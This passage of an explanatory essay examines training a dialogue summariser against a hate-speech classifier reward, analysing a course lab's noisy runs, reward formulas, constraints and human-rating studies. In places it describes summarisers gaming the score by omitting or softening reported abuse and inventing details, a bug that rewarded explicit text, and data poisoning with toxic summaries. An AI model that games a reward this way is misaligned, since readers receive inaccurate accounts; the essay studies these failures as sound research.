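The same forum participant posted a corrected version that selects the score by the label "nothate". Course staff acknowledged the problem and promised an update. In the thread's last message, they said they had not yet revised the notebook because they had found a further problem with scoring the dialogue and the summary together.

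While reorganising their code in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping only the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but flipping both kept the text fluent. The researchers had told their labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only such text, even when the prompt was innocent. They were asleep during the run and didn't discover the problem until training had finished.

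Their bug affected every output, so anyone who read a few samples would have noticed it. The lab's bug reverses the reward only for text classified as hate, so a developer could run the code on clean data for years without noticing. It also leaves the KL penalty intact, so any hateful text it encouraged would probably be fluent.

### Rewarding each sentence separately

So far the summariser has received one reward for the whole summary. If a three-sentence summary gets a bad score, the score doesn't show which sentence caused it. PPO has to learn this by comparing many summaries.

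*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) instead gives a reward after each sentence, using Perspective's toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1. The reward for a sentence is the score of the text before it minus the score of the text including it, so a sentence that makes the text more toxic gets a negative reward.

Suppose a summary's toxicity score is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.45 after the third. If an empty text counts as 0, the rewards are:

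- first sentence: 0 − 0.05 = −0.05
- second sentence: 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55
- third sentence: 0.60 − 0.45 = +0.15

They add up to −0.45, which is the starting score minus the final score. This works for any number of sentences, because every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(T₀ − T₁) + (T₁ − T₂) + … + (T_L₋₁ − T_L) = T₀ − T_L

T₀ is the toxicity of the empty text, and T_L is the toxicity of the full text of L sentences. The whole-text reward in the same study was 1 − T_L. It differs from the per-sentence total only by a constant, so both rank finished texts identically as long as training doesn't discount later rewards. The per-sentence version gives PPO earlier and more precise feedback about where the toxicity came from.

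Wu and colleagues tested the whole-text reward and the per-sentence rewards on GPT-2 large, using prompts known to provoke toxic text. They took the highest toxicity score among four continuations of each prompt, then averaged these scores over all prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with per-sentence rewards. Perplexity, a rough measure of fluency (lower is better), was 9.58 before training, 11.75 with the whole-text reward and 9.77 with per-sentence rewards.

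The runs differed in their KL penalty as well as in the timing of the rewards. The penalty had a weight of 0.3 in the whole-text run and 0.1 in the per-sentence run, and a weaker penalty generally allowed lower toxicity. Wu and colleagues had searched the same range of settings for both runs and picked ones that gave similar fluency, so the weaker penalty may fairly count as a benefit of per-sentence rewards. However, Perspective supplied both the reward and the final measurement, so the result shows a faster and greater improvement in the score, which readers would not necessarily notice.

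The benefit would probably be smaller in the lab, where the printed summaries have only one to three sentences. The method also needs a classifier call for each sentence instead of one for the whole summary. It would make more sense for a summariser of long meetings, where one nasty sentence can spoil an otherwise good page.

### Adding a reward for summary quality

None of these rewards depends on whether the summary is any good. A developer can add a second reward for quality, for example from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of summaries. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

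R(x,y) = w_q · q(x,y) + w_s · s(y) − KL penalty

Here q is the quality reward, s is the reward from the hate-speech classifier, and w_q and w_s are weights that the developer chooses. The weights alone don't show how much each reward influences the total, because the two rewards have different scales. A weight that suits a probability between 0 and 1 may be far too large for a raw logit that can differ by eight points between texts.

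Small changes in the weights can have large effects. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a model to answer questions from Wikipedia passages, using separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, with the others fixed, made the answers 46% longer. The share of sentences that the accuracy model marked as correct rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of sentence parts that the relevance model passed fell from 64% to 43%.

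Removing a reward altogether did more damage. When Wu and colleagues dropped the reward for accuracy, 64% of sentences were marked as correct, compared with 83% with all three rewards. The model answered briefly, ignored the passages and made things up. Answering from a passage is similar to summarising it, so a summariser trained without a reward for accuracy could develop the same faults.

A weighted sum also lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. In an example adapted from Wang and colleagues, one summary has a 90% chance of being good and a 90% chance of being "not hate", while another has a 99% chance of being good but only a 45% chance of being "not hate". The logits of each pair add up to 4.39, so a plain sum of logits rewards both summaries equally, although the second is more likely than not to be hateful.

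Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the two summaries different rewards. The sum is the logarithm of the probability that a summary has both properties, and that probability is 0.81 for the balanced summary and 0.45 for the other. With β at 1, perfect training would multiply the odds of the balanced summary over the other by 1.8. High quality can still offset only a limited amount of hate, because the logarithm for quality can't rise above 0 while the logarithm for "not hate" can fall without limit.

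This interpretation assumes that people who have read the text judge the two properties independently. That is doubtful for summaries, since a reader who finds a summary insulting may also call it bad. The approach still worked well in practice for Wang and colleagues. A separate evaluator model rated their chatbots better on helpfulness and harmlessness together at every strength of the KL penalty, while training on the plain sum usually improved one at the expense of the other.

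### Setting a limit on hate

A developer may find it easier to say how much hate is acceptable than how many points of quality it is worth. *Safe RLHF* (2023) turns harmlessness into a constraint. Training maximises the average reward for helpfulness, as long as the average cost, a measure of harm, stays within a limit:

maximise E[r(x,y)] subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ d

E is the average over the policy's outputs, r is the reward for helpfulness, c is the cost and d is the limit. *Safe RLHF* computes the cost with a model trained on people's judgements of harm. A hate-speech classifier could replace that model, though it covers a much narrower range of harms.

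PPO can't handle a constraint directly, so the method converts it into a penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the resulting objective as the average of r − λ(c − d), where r is the reward and λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that is adjusted during training. Suppose c is the probability of hate, the limit d is 0.01 and λ is currently 5. If a batch of summaries averages 0.03, hate is 0.02 over the limit. With a step size of 50, λ rises by 50 × 0.02 = 1, to 6, and hate is penalised more heavily in the next batch. If a later batch averages 0.005, λ falls by 0.25, though it can't go below zero.

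The result is still a weighted sum, but the developer sets the limit on hate and training determines the weight, λ. Once hate stays under the limit, λ can shrink to zero, and then making harmless summaries even blander no longer raises the reward. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines fixed weights and limits in one formula, so a developer could weight accuracy against brevity and set a limit only on hate.

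An average can hide a few hateful summaries. If 99 summaries have a hate probability of 0 and one has a probability of 1, the average is 0.01 and the limit holds. *Safe RLHF* aims to make every response safe but constrains the average because the stricter condition is too hard to enforce. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a single response as safe only if its own cost is at or below zero, whereas the usual constraint applies to the expected cost.

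Using a raw logit as the cost makes this worse, because harmless text then has a negative cost. With the "hate" logit as the cost and a limit of 0, two sentences like the mild film remark, at −2.49 each, would more than cancel out the text with a "hate" logit of 2.82, to which the classifier gives a hate probability of 99.7%. If the cost is a probability instead, harmless summaries can lower the average but can't cancel out a hateful one, because a probability can't go below zero.

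Later methods try to make the limit more dependable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* does not guarantee that the finished model meets the limit, and adds a statistical test that does so at a chosen confidence level. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model is writing. All of these limits apply to the measured cost, so even a guaranteed limit on a classifier's score does not cover hate speech that the classifier misses.

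A developer can also cap the reward, since the raw logit has no upper limit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a form of PPO that raises a reward only until it reaches a target. To find the target, the researchers train without the KL penalty and compare the reward with the scores of a more trusted model. They repeat this several times and choose the most cautious stopping point. For a hate-speech reward, this would require a trusted measure of how hateful the summaries are, such as readers' ratings.

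## What the score measures when the text is a summary

Training can make summaries less hateful only if the score depends on what the summary says, whichever formula turns the score into a reward. This is the second premise of the argument, and the course lab is a good place to test it because Fernando and several learners have published the numbers from their runs.

### Thirteen runs of the lab

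Fernando trained the lab's summariser on ten batches of 16 dialogues to reduce its "toxicity", the lab's term for the hate probability from Meta's classifier. Over 11 test dialogues, the average rose from 0.030 before training to 0.043 after.

Fernando also printed two summaries for each of 20 test dialogues, one from each model, with their rewards. The reward rose for 8 dialogues and fell for 12. The average rise was 0.03, which is smaller than its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) of about 0.08, so these results don't support the notebook's closing claim of "a significant difference!"

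There were only 11 dialogues, so if one of them had scored 0.15 lower after training, Fernando's whole increase would have disappeared. The summariser's word choice is also partly random, so the same model gets a different average in each test.

Three threads in the course forum show how large this random variation is: *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification*, *Feedback on Lab 3* and *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification*. The table lists their runs, Fernando's, and two from the thread that Chris started, ordered by score before training. It leaves out runs for which the learner gave only a percentage.

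| Run | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification* | 0.0420 | 0.0179 | −0.0241 |
| *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification*, first learner | 0.0378 | 0.0430 | +0.0052 |
| Same thread, fourth learner | 0.0355 | 0.0305 | −0.0050 |
| Same thread, third learner | 0.0315 | 0.0357 | +0.0042 |
| Fernando | 0.0297 | 0.0434 | +0.0137 |
| *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification*, second learner | 0.0292 | 0.0291 | −0.0001 |
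| Chris | 0.0270 | 0.0441 | +0.0171 |
| *Feedback on Lab 3*, second run | 0.0249 | 0.0421 | +0.0172 |
| Reply to Chris | 0.0183 | 0.0286 | +0.0103 |

If the learners left the notebook unchanged, every "before" score comes from the same untrained model summarising the same 11 dialogues. These scores still range from 0.018 to 0.042. Judging by that spread, two tests of an unchanged model would typically differ by about 0.010, so Fernando's increase of 0.014 is not unusual.

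The pattern in the table also suggests chance. The run with the highest starting score improved the most, and four of the five runs that started below 0.030 got worse by at least 0.010. Scores change this way when an unusually high or low first measurement is followed by a more typical one.

Four more runs have only percentages. In *Feedback on Lab 3*, the score improved by 20% in one learner's first run and got worse by 23% for another learner. It improved by 10% in *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?* and got worse by 56% in *Lab 3*. That makes 5 improvements and 8 deteriorations in 13 runs, but people are more likely to post when a result puzzles them, so the count isn't evidence that training usually makes the score worse. When the learner with the 20% improvement ran the same notebook again, the score got worse by 69%.

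These runs can't show either success or failure, because the lab uses only 11 of its 2,005 test dialogues to save time. A real improvement of 10% would lower the average by only 0.003, and detecting that reliably would take roughly a thousand dialogues, judging by the same spread.

### Scoring the dialogue and the summary together

A larger test would reduce the noise, but the lab would still be measuring the wrong text. In both training and testing, it gives the classifier the dialogue and summary joined together. The dialogues are 200 to 1,000 characters long, while most of the summaries are one or two sentences. Most of the classifier's input is therefore the dialogue, which the summariser can't change.

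The effect is visible in Fernando's 20 pairs. A conversation about buying a hat got rewards of 0.77 and 1.30 with its two summaries, while one about a contract for shirts got 3.15 and 3.14. Neither conversation is hateful. Across the 20 dialogues, the standard deviation of the reward is about 0.55 between dialogues and 0.26 between two summaries of the same dialogue, so differences between dialogues account for about 80% of the variance.

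Some of the source dialogue's effect on the score would remain if the classifier scored only the summaries, because any two summaries of a quarrel both describe it. The effect is a problem for training either way, because a summariser has no control over which dialogues it is given.

PPO partly corrects for this by comparing each reward with a baseline, which is a running prediction of the reward. Suppose the baseline for each dialogue is the average of its two rewards. For the hat conversation the baseline is 1.04, and the two summaries' rewards are 0.27 below and 0.27 above it. The rewards for the two contract summaries are within 0.005 of their baseline. With these baselines, training favours the better-scoring hat summary, although its raw reward is far below that of either contract summary.

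A baseline that depends only on the dialogue reduces noise without changing which summaries training favours in the long run. Without one, PPO would need roughly five times as many summaries here to estimate the effect of wording with the same precision.

The lab's baseline is probably poor, though. It comes from a component with 769 new parameters, trained on only 160 dialogues over ten batches. A developer could get a better baseline by having the policy write several summaries of each dialogue and subtracting their average reward.

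Some effects of joining the texts are beyond any baseline. The joined score can be split into three parts:

r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)

Here a(x) depends only on the dialogue x, b(y) depends only on the summary y, and c(x,y) depends on the combination. The baseline can cancel a(x) but not c(x,y). If a dialogue is full of slurs, the classifier may give the joined text a high hate probability whatever the summary contains, so a nasty summary barely lowers the policy's reward. After a long, friendly dialogue, a five-word insult in the summary may hardly affect the score. In both cases the score barely differs between a good and a bad summary, and subtracting a baseline can't restore that difference.

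A baseline also does not help a filter that compares the joined score with a fixed threshold. Such a filter would discard a good summary because of the dialogue it summarises.

Two summaries of the same dialogue can get clearly different rewards for reasons unrelated to hate. *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?*, written by a learner, examines the pair with the largest gain, about 0.6 points. In the dialogue, Alice apologises for having to cancel a visit to Mrs Brown because her mother is ill. The old summary was garbled, and the new one, which got the higher reward, said that Alice "doesn't want to visit her". Neither summary is hateful, but the new one makes Alice sound less kind than she was.

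In one of Fernando's examples, a couple come home to find that a burglar has taken their television and stereo. After training, the summariser wrote that the couple had decided to open the window and found the items "borrowed". This earned a reward 0.20 higher than its summary from before training, which had at least mentioned a break-in.

### Too little hate to learn from

Scoring only the summary would remove the dialogue's direct influence on the score, but PPO would still need some hateful summaries to compare with harmless ones, and the lab has very few. In the course video, the instructor says that the dataset is not very toxic and that a more toxic one would show a much larger difference. A reply in the forum thread *Lab 3 Qualitative Evaluation of PPO model; wonky results* gives the same explanation. The *trl documentation*, Hugging Face's guide to the software library the lab uses,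 attributes the modest improvement in its own example to the original model not having been trained to write toxic text.

Suppose 1% of the summariser's outputs were hateful, which is probably too high for conversations about hats and contracts. Ten batches of 16 would contain one or two hateful summaries on average, with a one in five chance of containing none. The 11 test summaries would have about a 90% chance of containing none. The averages in the forum posts would therefore mostly reflect differences in how the classifier scores harmless texts.

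Newer and larger models leave even less to correct. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tried to control the toxicity of summaries with steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the researcher adds to a model's internal activations while it writes, to push the text towards or away from some quality. They tested thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on messenger-style dialogues, news articles and scientific papers.

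When Braun and colleagues steered summaries away from toxicity, nothing measurable changed, because there was almost no toxicity to remove. In the news summaries of the smallest Llama model, the average toxicity score was 0.00 with an ordinary prompt. Asking for a summary "using toxic and harmful language" raised the average only to 0.01. Strong steering towards toxicity raised it to 0.10 but damaged the text, and in other models it often produced loops of abusive words. Their classifiers were different from the lab's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the dialogues were similar everyday chat.

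Researchers sometimes remove the rare nasty examples from their data. *ConvoSumm* (2021), a benchmark of conversations with human-written summaries, automatically filtered out Reddit examples that contained inappropriate language. This is sensible because it spares the people writing the summaries from having to read them. But training or testing a summariser on such data leaves out the conversations in which a hate-speech score would matter most.

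The instructor's remedy is to use more toxic data. That works for a model that only continues a text, since it can learn to write something else. A summariser doesn't have that option, because it has to tell the reader what is in the source text, including any abuse.

### When the summary has to report abuse

Suppose Omar asks a colleague, Pete, to swap shifts so he can go to Friday prayers. Pete replies that Muslims are vermin and that he will hit Omar if he asks again. Omar says he will tell their manager, Jane. Here are four ways to summarise the conversation for Jane.

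| Approach | Summary | What Jane learns |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting | Omar asked Pete to swap shifts. Pete said "Muslims are vermin" and threatened to hit him. Omar will tell Jane. | What Pete did and the words he used |
| Reporting | Omar asked Pete to swap shifts. Pete insulted Muslims and threatened to hit him. Omar will tell Jane. | What Pete did, but not his words |
| Softening | Omar and Pete disagreed about swapping shifts, and things got heated. Omar will talk to Jane. | There was an argument, and either man might have been at fault |
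| Omitting | Omar asked Pete to swap shifts, and Pete refused. | Nothing about the insult or the threat |

Jane needs one of the first two. If she has to decide on disciplinary action, she probably needs the quotation, because "insulted Muslims" is the summariser's judgement, which she can't check without the original words.

A classifier that reads only the summary would most likely rank them in the opposite order, with omitting and softening at the top and quoting at the bottom. This is a prediction based on how such classifiers behave, not a measurement. The quotation contains a plainly hateful sentence, and the report puts an insult and a threat next to the name of a religious group. The lab's own test sentence about the "terrible, dumb and stupid" film also reports what someone said, and it received a hate probability of 0.74.

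A classifier that followed Vidgen and colleagues' guidelines perfectly would label all four summaries harmless. Meta's classifier may well do the same, since it did well on the harmless cases in HateCheck, which include quotations. But a classifier used as a reward can still favour one harmless summary over another. If the hate probability were 0.10 for quoting and 0.01 for omitting, both summaries would pass a filter with a threshold of 0.5, but training on the score would favour omitting. With the raw "not hate" logit as the reward, the two rewards would differ by about 1.2 points, assuming the midpoint of the two logits stays the same, which is more than any of the 20 changes in Fernando's run.

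The lab's practice of joining the texts probably hides this conflict, because Pete's remark would be in the scored text in all four cases and the summaries' scores would be closer together. If a developer corrects this practice by scoring the summary alone, the reward for leaving out Pete's remark becomes stronger.

A developer can test how much a classifier reacts to the form of a remark rather than its content by using the method in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026). A language model paraphrases each online comment twice, keeping its meaning and degree of rudeness. One version still addresses the other person as "you", while the second refers to them in the third person. Summaries make the same change when they turn "I'll hit you" into "Pete threatened to hit him". A developer could build such pairs from dialogues and check whether the reported version gets a fair score.

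A high hate score does sometimes coincide with an inaccuracy. If a summariser dropped the words "Pete said" and wrote only that Muslims are vermin, the summary would be both hateful and inaccurate. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in dialogue summaries, calls this viewpoint distortion, where a summary presents a speaker's statement as fact. A hate-speech classifier can help to catch that error, provided it gives the version with "Pete said" a lower score.

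Thin evidence suggests that rewarding pleasant wording changes what summaries tell the reader. *Flan-T5 (base-sized) Dialogue Summarization with reduced toxicity using RLAIF* warns that its model's summaries can be short and "might sometimes(rarely) miss the important message". In its sample dialogue, Dean feels sick and suspects something he ate. The summary says what he ate and where, but not that he is sick. The developer doesn't show a summary from before training, so the omission may be an ordinary mistake of a small model.

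AI Office Hours' *Harnessing LLM Alignment* describes a FLAN-T5 news summariser trained with classifier rewards for grammar and neutral tone. The classifiers scored only the summary, so the rewards didn't measure whether it kept the article's meaning. The trained model used words like "announced" where the old one had used "scrapped". That is harmless if the sentence still says that something was cancelled, but changing "scrapped a project" to "announced a project" reverses the meaning.

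Braun and colleagues found a clearer effect with steering vectors. When they steered strongly towards positive sentiment, models sometimes invented good news, and steering towards negative sentiment produced invented bad news. Larger models were less affected. Steering isn't reinforcement learning, and the target was sentiment rather than hate, but the two are similar in that the model has to change its tone while the source text stays the same.

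### The case for softening

Some developers want summaries to soften abuse, and they have good reasons. Braun and colleagues write that summaries "must not reproduce hateful, harassing, or threatening language". A summary often appears where its reader hasn't chosen to see abuse, such as on a phone's lock screen. If a summary on Omar's phone quotes Pete, it insults Omar a second time, and the words now come from a product he paid for. A child may be reading over his shoulder. Anyone who wants the full conversation can usually open it with a tap.

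There is also a good argument that tone and information can be separated. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) gives a prompt for cleaning up offensive web conversations for use as training data. The model looks for true facts about the world in the conversation, writes a question and answer for each one, and then rewrites the text in neutral language with as much of the original detail as possible, which removes only the insults if this works.

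The prompt's examples contain facts like "Pierce Brosnan played James Bond in Goldeneye", but the most important fact in Pete and Omar's conversation is that Pete insulted and threatened someone. That fact consists of the language the model is instructed to make inoffensive. Losing it hardly matters in training data, because nobody will use the text to find out what Pete did, but Jane would use the summary for that purpose. Even when the facts can be separated from the offensive language, they are hard to keep. *Text Detoxification* reports that existing methods often struggle to remove toxicity and preserve meaning at the same time.

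Softening also shifts blame. "Omar and Pete disagreed" makes both men sound equally responsible, which is unfair to Omar. Over many summaries, such wording would protect abusers from the consequences of their actions, and this would be hard to notice because each summary would look polite and reasonable.

Most of the arguments for softening a summary support reporting that someone used hateful language without repeating it. The summary on Omar's lock screen can report that Pete insulted Muslims and threatened him, and leave out the sentence about vermin. This satisfies Braun and colleagues' rule as they phrase it, because the rule covers reproducing hateful language but not mentioning that somebody used it. Understating what happened is harder to defend, except perhaps for readers such as young children.

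Some readers need summaries that show abuse rather than soften it. *SafeSpeech* (2025) is a tool for analysing sexist and abusive language in conversations. It labels the toxic messages, then instructs a summariser to take those labels into account so that the summaries still show the abuse. A later step uses the summaries to analyse how each speaker behaves. The summariser is built on a larger version of FLAN-T5, the model family that the lab trains to soften summaries. A single hate score can't serve both purposes, because it contains no information about who will read the summary.

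### Comparing the summary with its source

A hateful quotation in a summary may be accurate if the source text is abusive, but if the source is a conversation about shirts, any hate in the summary must have come from the summariser. A developer can account for this difference by scoring the summary relative to its source.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) describes a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker slips doctored examples into a summariser's training data. One kind of doctored example pairs an ordinary article with a toxic summary. The defence estimates how strongly each training example influences the model, selects the most influential 20%, and checks their summaries with Meta's Llama Guard 4. It treats a summary as suspicious if Llama Guard marks it as unsafe although the source is neutral.

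Their formula for this check contains only the summary, so a developer who copied the formula without the surrounding text would get an ordinary summary-only score. They also use the check to choose examples for the model to unlearn, not as a reward, and turning it into a reward takes some care.

Subtracting the source's hate probability h(x) from the summary's h(y) and penalising the difference does not change which summary gets the lowest penalty. Every summary of Pete and Omar's conversation has the same source, so h(x) is only another baseline. Subtracting it lowers all four penalties by the same amount, and omitting is still penalised least.

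The penalty has to stop at zero instead:

penalty = max(0, h(y) − h(x))

Suppose the conversation has a hate probability of 0.90, and the four summaries have 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The penalty is zero for all four, so leaving out the abuse does not lower it. The penalty applies only to hate that the summariser adds, so if a summary of the shirt contract has a hate probability of 0.40 and the contract itself has 0.01, the penalty is 0.39.

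This rule is too lenient when the source is abusive. When h(x) is 0.90, the summariser could add an insult, or claim that Omar made the remark about vermin, without being penalised, as long as the summary scored no higher than the conversation. The rule can also be too strict. In a long dialogue with one hateful line, the friendly lines may lower h(x), so that an accurate report of the hateful line is penalised as added hate. Scoring each turn separately and using the highest score as h(x) would address the second fault but not the first.

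In another check, Thota and Nilizadeh compare the source and the summary directly, rating the sentiment of each as negative, neutral or positive and counting the steps between them. They flag only a difference of two steps, where the sentiment has reversed. Softening would usually pass, because turning Pete's threat into "things got heated" moves the sentiment from negative to neutral at most.

### Rewarding faithfulness and coverage

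A developer can also add a reward for faithfulness. Thota and Nilizadeh check facts with AlignScore, which compares a summary with its source and gives a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the source supports the summary. As part of a reward, this would penalise the claim that Omar made the remark about vermin, as well as the "borrowed" television and Alice's supposed reluctance to visit.

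A faithfulness score that checks only whether the source supports what the summary says wouldn't penalise omission. The conversation supports every word of "Omar asked Pete to swap shifts, and Pete refused", so that summary would score well. The softened version would probably do well too, since things did get heated. The safest way to be faithful in this sense is to say very little, so combining a hate score with a faithfulness score could push the summariser even harder towards short, bland summaries.

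The reward also needs to measure coverage, meaning how much of the important content the summary keeps. *DIAL-SUMMER* counts a missed turn of the conversation as a different type of error from, for example, swapping the speakers. But a good summary has to leave out most turns, so a coverage score must give more weight to the ones that matter. One option is to adapt the questions from *Generative Data Refinement*. A language model could write questions about the source, such as "Did anyone threaten anyone?", and check whether a reader could answer them from the summary alone. A summary would pass if it quoted or reported the threat, and fail if it softened or omitted it.

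If the reward includes coverage and faithfulness, and the hate penalty stops at zero, the developer still has to choose whether summaries should quote hateful language or describe it. The choice depends on the product. A human resources tool might keep the exact words, while summaries on a phone might never repeat a slur.

Testing whether a trained summariser still reports abuse requires conversations that contain abuse. *How Did We Get Here?* (2024) uses suitable data from a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Each conversation that ended in a toxic comment, which moderators then removed, is paired with a civil one on the same topic. The researchers worried that very general summaries would be useless, since "Speaker1 disagreed with Speaker2" fits almost any conversation in the collection. A developer could summarise both conversations in each pair, including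 the toxic comment, and ask people to identify the abusive one from the summaries. If they can only guess, the summariser has learned to leave out the abuse, even if its hate score is good.

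## Whether training against the score makes text less harmful

The third premise is that training which improves the score also reduces harm as people judge it. The course lab can't test this, because its 11 test dialogues are too few to show even whether the score improved. Better evidence comes from models that continue text, because researchers can give them prompts that provoke abuse, so there is plenty of toxic output for training to reduce.

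### Three models from Hugging Face

Hugging Face trained two sizes of GPT-Neo and one of GPT-J, open models from the research group EleutherAI, using the "not hate" logit from Meta's classifier as the reward. It then had each model write 30-token continuations of toxic comments from a dataset not used in training, and scored 400 results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Fall | Standard error of the fall |
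|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 0.1627 | 0.1148 | 0.0479 | 0.0195 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 0.1884 | 0.0916 | 0.0968 | 0.0191 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 0.1699 | 0.1510 | 0.0189 | 0.0206 |

The last column is calculated from the standard deviations that Hugging Face published, which are large because most continuations score near 0 and a few near 1. If the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √((s₁² + s₂²)/400), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after training. For GPT-J, the standard deviations are 0.3033 and 0.2798, so the standard error is 0.0206.

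GPT-J's score fell by less than one standard error, so the fall could easily be chance. The larger GPT-Neo's score fell by five standard errors, which chance can't plausibly explain, and the smaller GPT-Neo's fell by about two and a half. If the models continued the same 400 comments before and after training, comparing the scores comment by comment might be more precise, but that can't be done from the published averages.

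GPT-J's weak result doesn't show that the method fails on larger models, because Hugging Face found the largest models hard to train. It suggests bigger batches and freezing fewer layers. But the three models are the best of its runs, and this selection can make the method look better than it is.

### Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, report a much larger improvement. They trained GPT-2 large using Perspective's toxicity score as the reward, reversed so that 1 means non-toxic. Quark, their algorithm, repeats three steps:

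1. The model continues a set of prompts, and Perspective scores the results.
2. The program sorts all the texts collected so far into five equal groups by score, and puts a marker for the group in front of each prompt.
3. The model learns to predict the texts in all five groups from their prompts and markers. A KL penalty keeps it close to the original GPT-2.

The model therefore learns which kind of text goes with each marker, and a user who wants harmless text starts with the marker for the best group. The program also starts with that marker whenever it collects new texts, so the best group keeps improving. Unlike PPO, Quark doesn't need a running prediction of the reward.

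The test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations of each. With the original GPT-2, Perspective rated at least one of the 25 as toxic for 52% of prompts. This fell to 4.4% after training with PPO and 3.5% with Quark. On story-writing prompts, which the training had not included, the figure fell from 61% to 4.8% with PPO and 1.8% with Quark.

The text stayed readable. Perplexity rose from 11.3 to 14.3 with PPO and to 12.5 with Quark. A version of GPT-2 with extra training on non-toxic web text had a perplexity of 31.2 and still produced a toxic continuation for 36% of prompts.

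### What human raters noticed

Lu and colleagues also had human raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compare two models' continuations of the same prompt and pick the one that was less "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable". The table gives the raters' choices next to Perspective's results for the same kind of prompt. The second column omits Quark's figure, which is 3.5%.

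| Model compared with Quark | Prompts with a toxic text among 25 | Quark less toxic, according to raters | Other model less toxic, according to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 52.0% | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-2 with extra training on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-2 trained with PPO | 4.4% | 12% | 12% |

The first row supports the premise. When raters saw a difference between Quark and the original GPT-2, they favoured Quark three to one, and the ratio was the same on the story prompts (18% to 6%). They also found Quark's text more fluent and more relevant to the prompt, so it had not become less toxic by turning into nonsense.

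The raters' result isn't directly comparable with Perspective's, mainly because the Perspective measure is based on the worst of 25 texts, while the raters compared single texts. This difference matters when reading the raters' result, which looks much weaker. Quark removed more than nine tenths of the toxicity by one Perspective measure, yet the raters favoured neither text in 72% of pairs.

If every GPT-2 text has the same chance p of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text among 25 is 1 − (1 − p)^25, which equals 0.52 when p is about 0.029. A single GPT-2 text would then be toxic about 2.9% of the time and, by the same calculation, a single Quark text about 0.14% of the time. The true average for GPT-2 is somewhat higher because prompts differ. Most pairs that raters saw would contain no toxic text from either model, so even a perfect detoxifier could not win many of the comparisons.

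The measures also count different things. Perspective's figure includes only texts that score above a threshold, while a rater can prefer the milder of two texts that both score below it. That would explain how GPT-2 could lose 21% of comparisons even though far fewer of its texts are toxic. A win in a comparison doesn't show how bad the losing text was, so nobody can convert "21% to 7%" into a percentage of harm removed.

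Another experiment by Lu and colleagues supports this explanation. They used Quark to train GPT-2 to write positive text, and raters compared its text with the original GPT-2's in the same way. Raters found the Quark-trained model's text more positive in 58% of pairs and the original's more positive in 4%. Nearly every text has some sentiment, so raters can see a change in sentiment within a single pair, but they would mostly miss a change in something rare.

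The other two rows give less reason to rely on small differences in the score. By Perspective's measure, the model given extra training on non-toxic text produced a toxic continuation for ten times as many prompts as Quark did, but raters split evenly between the two. They also split evenly between Quark and PPO, although Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every alternative. There were at most 200 comparisons for each pair of models on these prompts, so raters could have missed a true difference of several points.

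The human evidence for PPO, the algorithm used in the course lab, is indirect because the raters never compared it with the original GPT-2. PPO tied with Quark on one set of prompts and lost to it by 8% to 15% on the other.

### Newer methods and models

Later methods have pushed Perspective's score even lower. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 mark the toxic phrases in each continuation, which gave PPO a separate reward at those words. With GPT-2 large, 0.7% of prompts led to at least one toxic text among 25. When Llama 2, a newer model with 7 billion parameters, both wrote the text and marked its own toxic phrases, the share was 3.7%, compared with 12.5% for ordinary PPO and about 31% when they gave Llama 2 only instructions and an example. No raters judged the toxicity of these texts.

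*RL-IF* describes training the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo with PPO, using Meta's classifier as the reward. The method discards samples that are likely to hold back later progress, and it reduced measured toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training.

Researchers working on current models more often take the reward from a safety judge, usually a language model that estimates whether an answer is unsafe. They usually train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.

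*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports training models this way, with the probability from a judge called Jev as the reward, and testing them on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. After training, attacks on a Llama model succeeded 4.0% of the time in one run and 15.3% in another. The success rate of attacks on a Qwen model fell to about a fifth of its earlier level.

However, the Llama model's ordinary answers got worse. All 15 saved versions lost to the original model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Adding a reward for helpfulness fixed this for Llama, which then beat the original in 59% and 53% of comparisons in its two runs, but Qwen still lost to its original. In three of the four runs, attacks succeeded no more often than with the safety reward alone. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) includes helpfulness from the start, with a judge that scores answers to risky prompts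 for both safety and helpfulness.

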